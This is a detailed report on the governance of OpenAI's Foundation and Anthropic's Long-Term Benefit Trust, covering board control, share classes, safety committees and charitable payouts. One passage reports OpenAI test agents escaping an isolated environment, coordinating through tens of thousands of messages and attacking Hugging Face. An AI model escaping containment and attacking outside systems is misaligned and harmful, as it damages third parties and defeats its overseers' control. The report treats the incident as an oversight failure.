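| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | $20 billion | Nobody, once a charity has the shares |
| Company match | 558 million | 3.3% | $46 billion | Nobody, once a charity has the shares |
| Total | about 3.0 billion | 17.7% | $249 billion | |

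The total is a little short of Anthropic's figure. TechCrunch may have underestimated what employees have pledged, or Anthropic may be counting shares that people have already given away. Either way, the claim is roughly right about what people intend to give. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

"Dedicated" is a strong word for these shares, however, because about 45% of them depend on a promise that the founders can withdraw, and another 28% belong to a subsidiary of the company. Only the remaining 27%, from the employees and the match, are being transferred to outside owners under a programme that is already running. Token Runner points out that only the 5% in the fund was new in October, since the pledges and the match already existed.

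Anthropic has promised far less money to particular recipients. In November it pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local organisations. A spokesperson said the gift did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. In June Anthropic pledged $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI.

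### Who votes the charities' shares

Anthropic's listing papers include two irrevocable proxies that give Amodei the votes on shares held by two charity funds (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A proxy is an authority to vote shares that belong to someone else, and the owner cannot withdraw an irrevocable one. Without the proxies, a gift of voting shares would normally give the funds votes as well as money. The proxies cover shares that other people give to the funds, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*.

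The two funds keep the economic rights, so the arrangement takes no money from the causes they support. But a fund that thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission could not use those shares to vote against the management, and Amodei can gain votes when his colleagues donate shares. The founders together already cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so the proxies probably make very little difference at present. They would matter more if the founders disagreed among themselves, because Amodei alone controls these votes.

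## What the OpenAI Foundation can decide

The OpenAI Foundation owns less than a quarter of OpenAI Group but chooses all of the company's directors. This power comes from a separate class of stock, called Class N, that only the Foundation holds. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no general vote.

### How a minority owner appoints the whole board

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the recapitalization, the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds Class N stock. It can also remove them. Because this control comes from the Class N stock, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.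 Dilution doesn't affect its power to appoint either. Class N seems to consist of one share. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, OpenAI Group may issue up to 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the one share above 17,870,000,000 is presumably the Class N share.

According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's charter, the other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI Group's board appears to have nine members, so they could remove up to three a year. If the Foundation has 22.3% of the votes and opposes a removal, the others need about 86% of the remaining votes. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so the other shareholders could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not install one of their own. If the Foundation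 sold all its ordinary shares to pay for grants, 67% of the other shareholders' votes would be enough to remove a director.

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately

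Investors cannot take control from the Foundation without its consent, but the Foundation's board can choose to give up control. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its own appointment rights. The state's attorney general cannot veto such a step but would have time to go to court.

OpenAI had not amended the charter by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Companies usually adopt a new charter when they go public, and OpenAI has so far filed its listing papers only confidentially. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights will survive the listing.

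### What California and Delaware required

Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two states obtained about 20 commitments in return for not opposing the recapitalization.

The most important one concerns safety and security issues, which OpenAI Group's directors must decide by the mission alone, ignoring "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" and every other interest. On other issues, they balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion but might help someone build a biological weapon. The directors could consider the good the model would do for its users, because the mission is to benefit humanity, but not the $10 billion.

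The rule does not cover other decisions in which money and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for leaving out lobbying, for example. Bracy notes that the charter does not define "safety and security decisions", so the company has some room to treat a difficult question as a commercial one.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can make OpenAI reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know which decisions need its approval in advance.

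The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

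*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but on a strict reading it may not have. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so the wording could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, and none appears to have done so.

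California's agreement also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and a public report every year on progress towards the mission. The board decides which directors are independent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to release it.

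### What control can do to investors' returns

The Foundation can reduce what shareholders earn, most directly by delaying a product. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year. If a new model would account for a fifth of that, a three-month delay would cost $2.5 billion in revenue. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

The Foundation can also refuse a sale. If a buyer offered twice the current share price for the whole company, the other shareholders could not accept on the company's behalf. They could sell their own shares to the buyer, but that would not give the buyer the power to choose the board.

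The company's directors decide on dividends under Delaware law, so the Foundation can influence dividends only indirectly. It could appoint directors who preferred to spend profits on safety research or computing. OpenAI is losing money, so this power will probably not matter for some years.

The California agreement also requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation free access to the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation wanted to use a large amount of computing for medical research, it could therefore pass part of the cost to the other shareholders. No one appears to have tested how much the word "reasonably" limits the Foundation.

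These powers do not let the Foundation cap investors' profits, because all OpenAI shareholders hold the same type of stock. If the Foundation owned 22% of the company and OpenAI had $100 billion to distribute, the Foundation could expect $22 billion and the other shareholders $78 billion. It could appoint directors who would withhold the whole dividend, but it would then lose its own $22 billion too. It cannot limit an investor's return to seven times the sum invested, or send the other shareholders' $78 billion to charity. Reducing the rights attached to their shares would require amending the charter, and Delaware law generally gives the affected class a vote on such an amendment.

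The Foundation also has less power to withhold AGI than the old nonprofit had. Microsoft's earlier rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept it off the market. The October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, including any human-level AI, through 2032, according to Transformer.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise could cost investors far more than a delayed release. The attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter as its principles. But *Not For Private Gain* argues that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

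### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The nonprofit's board has used its full power against management only once, under the old capped-profit structure. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public no details. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

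The nonprofit controlled the general partner that ran the business, so its directors could legally replace the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Microsoft learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. It had a veto over distributions and certain other major decisions, but could not use it to block the dismissal.

In practice, the board needed people to keep working for it. Brockman resigned the same day. Three days later, Satya Nadella said that Brockman and Altman would join Microsoft, and offered jobs to colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

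Microsoft could offer the staff a realistic alternative because it already had rights to use OpenAI's models and owned the computers they ran on. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept control of a company with almost no staff. The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but neither appointment ended the revolt. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back within five days of dismissing him.

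Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor became chair. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to these events.

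The crisis is strong evidence that a board cannot easily dismiss a popular chief executive whom the staff will follow. It is weaker evidence about the safety committee, because employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a model released two months late. Employees now hold uncapped shares, so they would lose more by walking out, but they also have more to gain from opposing a decision that would hurt the share price.

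### How the Foundation has used its powers since

Kolter testified about the committee's work in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance. The quoted passages give no dates, so some or all of the delays may predate the recapitalization. The length of the delays and the names of the models are not public either.

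The Foundation also used its power to appoint directors in July 2026, when it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Their companies are OpenAI customers. There is no public sign that the Foundation has removed a director or refused a sale since October 2025.

The safety committee faced its hardest test so far that same month, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

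Outsiders do not know what the committee heard about these warnings, or when. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. A power to halt releases would not have been enough because the harm occurred during testing, before any release. The committee also has authority over safety practices during development, but it can use that authority only if someone tells its members what is happening.

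Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough staff support. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is odd because the nonprofit is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

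Christiano's arrival gives the committee another member with technical expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He is more independent than a customer's chief executive would be and, given those views, would presumably be willing to delay a release. However, he has only one vote on the committee and cannot vote on the company's board.

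### Whether the control is real

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This overstates the case, because the old board tried to impose its judgment in 2023 and Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has delayed at least two models. But neither example shows the present Foundation overcoming determined opposition from the company.

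The more serious criticism is that the two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company are supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them does nothing for the mission and would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Such rights could be used to protect the mission or the directors, so their existence is little evidence of how the directors will use them.

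The overlap may extend to the safety committee. According to OpenAI, Altman was a member when Kolter joined in 2024. OpenAI removed Altman that September, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Christiano has since joined. If the other four are still members, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board.

Some directors have other financial interests in OpenAI's business. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares, and a partnership with Sierra, the company Taylor runs. In all, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. If OpenAI slowed down, it might buy less from those companies.

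The Foundation's own wealth also depends on the share price. At the March 2026 valuation, a decision that lowered the price by 10% would cost the Foundation about $19 billion, most of the amount it has promised to spend on health and AI resilience. The mission-only rule should exclude that loss from safety decisions, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder. But directors could still take the share price into account by reasoning that money for curing diseases serves the mission. A foundation without shares would avoid this conflict, but it would have far less money to give away.

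California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the settlement in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying his office had obtained concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Comparing the settlement with OpenAI's first plan supports him, because that plan would have ended nonprofit control. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both states can also go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

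Those rights are most useful for terms that an outsider can check, such as who appoints the directors and whether the state received notice. It would be much harder to prove that directors considered revenue when they approved a model, especially if they gave a plausible safety argument and the records were private. California has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, and its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could uncover some of those records.

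## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Like the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over a company's board, but the Trust has no financial stake in the company. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders control the other three seats through a special share they received when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

The trust does not limit what investors can earn. Class A and Class N shares carry the whole claim on Anthropic's profits, with no ceiling. If the company paid a $100 billion dividend, the holders of those shares would get all of it and the trust would get nothing. As at OpenAI, the affected shareholders would probably get a vote on any change that capped their returns, so the trust and the founders could not impose a cap on their own.

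### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that under ordinary company law only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which gives directors strong reasons to put shareholders first. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model have no such power. The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider harm to outsiders, but they don't answer to them. Anthropic wanted a shareholder that would judge directors on the company's mission as well as its profits.

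Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with the same aim as Anthropic, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances this aim with its shareholders' financial interests, so they could not properly elect directors who ignored profit.

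Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, someone else needs the right to do so. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives it to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, the same parties the trust is supposed to check. Members of the public who think the trustees are too close to management apparently cannot sue them. State attorneys general, who supervise charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, do not seem to have a similar role here.

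The trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. According to the lawyers' account, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, they decide by majority vote and give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. The short terms let the trustees quickly drop a colleague who does no work, but also one who dissents.

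The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information. It must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

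The 2023 announcement mentions only a right to notice for the trust, and, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, Anthropic's listing papers deny the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees who objected to a decision would probably have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote against it, or replace those directors. Some press accounts make the trust sound stronger. The Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), for example, describes it as able to block important decisions.

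### From one seat to four

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and by then Anthropic had redesigned it as the trust. The trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

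The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, more than a year before the deadline. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. Its other directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps, a technology executive who had been on the board for two years. Kreps stepped down in May, so the trust's directors formed a majority for only about five weeks.

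The seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust had elected three of the remaining six directors, and shareholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president) and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors with preferred shares. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei broke ties as chief executive. He would have decided if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it.

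The seat stayed empty for more than four months, leaving the trust without the majority it was entitled to. No shareholder had taken the seat away. Perhaps the trustees were looking for an unusually good candidate or did not expect a vote on which the seat would matter. Either way, they do not seem to have treated the majority as urgent.

The trustees themselves have changed a good deal. The first five were:

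- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who is now the chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US

Only Shah was still a trustee when Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by late October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, and the fifth seat was vacant.

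### The five classes of shares

Anthropic adopted a new charter for its listing, with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few specified matters |
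| N | Mainly business partners, and the Public Benefit Fund | Full | None, except where the law requires one |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | The other 49.9% of the general vote |

The trust used to hold 1,000 Class T shares with a very small financial claim. In September, Anthropic merged them into a single share with no financial claim and no expiry date.

The Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, however little of the company they own, and issuing new shares to other people would not reduce that figure. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Together the founders own roughly 9% on a fully diluted count, and would own less than 2% if they gave away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged.

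For now the founders also vote their own Class A shares. Judging by the first-day valuation, about 13.4 billion shares of all classes were outstanding after the listing. Amazon and Google held 28% of them as Class N, which carries no vote. The founders' 1.69 billion shares are therefore nearly a fifth of the voting stock and bring their total to almost 60% of the general vote.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest business partners from voting in its elections. According to the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google holds 13.4%, and neither has a general vote. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The cap probably applies to Amazon's share of the fully diluted stock, which is about 11%.

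### What public shareholders can decide

The general vote elects three directors, and the founders can decide all three, so the trust and the founders together choose the whole board. In its filing, Anthropic told prospective buyers that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any election or other shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The listing also removed the investors' seat on the board. In 2023 Anthropic created a directorship for its more recent investors to elect, so that the board would always hear their views. An earlier version of the charter also required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain major matters. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's directors could not have approved those matters alone. After the listing, investors vote in the same elections as the founders and can always be outvoted.

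Public shareholders can still decide a vote if the founders disagree. The founders' company casts the Class F votes as most of its members wish. If they have no majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish an annual report on the trust's work. If four founders oppose the proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. If the founders have no majority and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

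The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. Class A holders would then elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Even someone who bought most of the Class A stock might then need three annual elections to win all three seats, and the trust would still elect the other four directors.

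Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the founders or the rest of the board could use it to reject the trust's candidate, the trustees could fill only three of the seven board seats as they wished.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in it. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on changes with the company's directors. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

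The 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this failsafe might make the trust meaningless. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers had said how large the supermajority had to be. A two-thirds threshold might have let a few large investors together remove the trust's powers, while a 90% threshold would have let anyone with slightly more than 10% of the votes block this. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

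Another question in the post was what it meant for shareholders to "enforce" the trust. It probably means that they can sue, because a purpose trust needs someone who can, but that they cannot give the trustees orders. A large investor could still pressure the trustees by arguing in court that they had neglected shareholders' financial interests. That case would be hard to win, because the trustees have to balance several aims and a judge would probably give them a lot of discretion.

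loops found nothing in Anthropic's pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined. That agreement was also unpublished and could in principle have restricted whom the trustees appointed.

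Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing papers as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through Class E, which exists only for a few specified matters. If he is right, the 2024 post was correct that shareholders could override the trustees, but its worry about large investors mostly no longer applies. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

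The protection that the employees' vote gives the trust depends on the majority required. But even a high threshold might not help in a crisis over a popular chief executive. In 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman against the board, even though they had to threaten to quit to do so. Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders and keep their jobs.

Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in the result, because a long delay to a profitable model could reduce the value of their stock. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they might well side with the trust if it had clear evidence that a model was dangerous. The trust would be in a much weaker position if the risk were uncertain, since the founders could say that the trustees did not understand the technology.

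Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders could easily stay for another decade or more, so the trust may be at its weakest during the years when AI develops fastest. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the trust's power should increase as AI's effects on society became more profound. The trust has gained board seats in line with that plan, but the founders gained their special share in the same year that the trust reached a majority of the seats.

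Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ceasing to exist or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Its stated reason in the filing is to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic would then have roughly the protection of an ordinary public benefit corporation, which it considered insufficient when it created the trust.

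### How the trust could affect returns

The trust can reduce shareholders' profits only through the directors it elects. If it fills all four of its seats and those directors agree, they can outvote the other three. They could delay a model, spend more on security, or replace the chief executive with someone more cautious. Two of the directors it elected, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed to go public.

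At the share price of early December, a decision that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost its shareholders about $100 billion, of which the founders would bear about $9 billion before any gifts to charity. The trustees would lose nothing, because they are barred from having a financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation would lose billions if it made a similar decision about OpenAI, and would have less to give away. But the Anthropic directors who actually vote may own shares. Anthropic noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in stock to align their interests with shareholders'.

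Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted the trust to focus on extreme risks, for instance by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic dangers and protect those models from hostile governments instead of rushing to be first.

There appears to be no public case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting management on safety. This is only weak evidence that the directors defer to management, because boards rarely publish their votes and directors can change a plan by raising doubts before anyone votes. The trust's directors also actually held a majority for only a few weeks before the listing. But investors have no example from which to estimate how much profit the trust would give up for safety.

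Management does not seem to be planning any large sacrifice for safety on its own. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would slow development of the most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort, but he thinks the company is downplaying its willingness to make such sacrifices. That is plausible, since the filing was meant to sell shares and a company has little reason to advertise lower profits to buyers. If he is wrong, the trust's directors are most likely to be the ones who have to insist on a costly delay.

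They would also have to consider Anthropic's creditors and suppliers, who have rights under contracts instead of votes. Anthropic had promised to pay roughly $900 billion in total, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares. It could therefore pay for a year's delay, but its present cash would not cover all the later commitments. A board that held back products for several years would need to renegotiate those commitments or find new money.

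Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of that money to revenue targets, so a long delay might reduce Anthropic's financing as well as its sales. Zinner notes that a supplier may hold such contractual rights without having used them to press Anthropic. But the trust has no special power to stop a supplier from using them this way.

### The case for the founders' votes, and the case against

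Without the Class F share, the founders would lose most of their influence over the general vote as they gave their shares away. Public investors could then elect three directors and pass shareholder proposals. An activist fund could buy a few per cent of the company and campaign for faster releases or less spending on safety research. The trust's four directors could resist, but they would face a hostile minority on the board. Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

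The founders' votes also give the company some protection from the trust. Four or five trustees with no money at stake choose their own successors, and they could choose badly. If they elected incompetent directors, public shareholders could not remove those directors. The founders know the technology and would lose a great deal if the company failed, so it makes some sense to let them intervene. Requiring the employees' support as well prevents the founders from getting rid of the trust whenever they disagree with it.

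Extra votes for founders do not seem to put investors off. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, because the founders who can demand extra votes are usually those whose companies investors most want to own. The figures are also weak evidence about a company whose founders promise to accept lower profits for safety.

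The main argument against the design is that it requires the public to trust seven founders. The seven include the chief executive and the president, who are brother and sister, and together they held shares worth about $189 billion in early December. They have promised to give most of that away, but can change their minds. If the founders came to care more about winning the race than about safety, they would control three directors outright and need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who objected could do little except sell.

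The trust's power has also weakened one of the usual checks on management. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees. That notice alone does not let her veto a trustee, but it gives a founder time to object before the trustees choose.

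The trustees' backgrounds are another weakness. None of the four serving at the time of the filing had made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic describes it as one of their fields of expertise. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People with experience of central banking, health charities and national security may be good at choosing sensible directors and noticing when managers mislead them, but they would find it harder to challenge the founders on whether a particular model was safe to release. The trustees could fill the vacant fifth place with someone able to make that challenge.

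## What each device would pay at extreme valuations

A profit cap, a windfall clause or a charitable shareholding can send money to charity, unlike the power to choose directors. The amounts from these three devices differ enormously once a company becomes very valuable.

### One company at three sizes

The examples here assume an AI company that grows over fifteen years from $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation at its recapitalization, to $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion. Over that time it issues new shares equal to a quarter of its original number, about 1.5% a year, so a shareholder who buys none of them keeps 80% of their original percentage. Its yearly revenue is a fifth of its market value, and 20% of that revenue is profit. At $10 trillion it has $2 trillion of revenue and $400 billion of profit. At $100 trillion its revenue equals a sixth of the world's current annual output.

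The table gives the value of what charities would hold or receive at the end of the fifteen years.

| Device | Company worth $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old cap, never raised | $531 billion | $7.7 trillion | $79.7 trillion |
| Old cap, rising 20% a year | $18 billion | $3.9 trillion | $75.9 trillion |
| Windfall clause | nothing | $70 billion | $14.3 trillion |
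| 26% stake | $208 billion | $2.1 trillion | $20.8 trillion |
| 26% stake and a warrant | $208 billion | $2.3 trillion | $26.3 trillion |
| 5% stake, with every addition Anthropic's rule allows | $58 billion | $1.4 trillion | $20.8 trillion |
| 5% stake, with no additions | $40 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion |

The rows for the cap assume that investors and employees hold $269 billion of capped claims, the figure implied by the testimony in Musk's lawsuit. They also assume that the company's new shares are uncapped and that it pays out its whole value at the end. The windfall clause uses the brackets from the 2020 report and a gross world product of $120 trillion. It takes $2.8 billion a year from the $10 trillion company and $571 billion a year from the $100 trillion one. The table multiplies those payments by 25 to make them comparable with a shareholding, because the market values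 this company at 25 times its profit. The warrant gives the right to buy shares equal to 10% of the company's starting share count, at ten times the starting price.

The old cap would give charity by far the most at a $100 trillion valuation, where the yearly rise in the cap hardly matters. At $1 trillion, the rise matters more than anything else in the table. After fifteen years it would have increased capped claims from $269 billion to $4.1 trillion, so investors would take almost everything.

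At a valuation of $100 trillion, a 5% stake that grows by Anthropic's rule equals the fixed 26% stake. Eleven additions raise the 5% stake to 20.8% of the company, and dilution reduces the 26% stake to the same share. At lower valuations, the fixed stake is worth more.

### Which inputs are guesses

The documents behind these devices set only the 26%, the tenfold condition on the warrant, and Anthropic's 5% and 2%. The windfall brackets are an illustration from a proposal that no company has signed. The other numbers are assumptions, and the ranking depends on some of them.

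What the nonprofit gets under the cap depends most on how long the company takes to grow. With the cap's yearly rise, the nonprofit's residual is worth more than a 26% stake after fifteen years only if the company is then worth more than about $7 trillion. If the company took twenty-five years to reach $10 trillion, with the same dilution, the capped claims would have grown to $25.7 trillion. The nonprofit would get about $177 billion, less than a tenth of what the 26% stake would be worth. If the cap never rose, the nonprofit would still get $7.7 trillion.

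The total of the capped claims matters much less at the highest valuations. If the claims totaled $800 billion instead of $269 billion and never rose, the residual would disappear at a valuation of $1 trillion but fall by less than 1% at $100 trillion.

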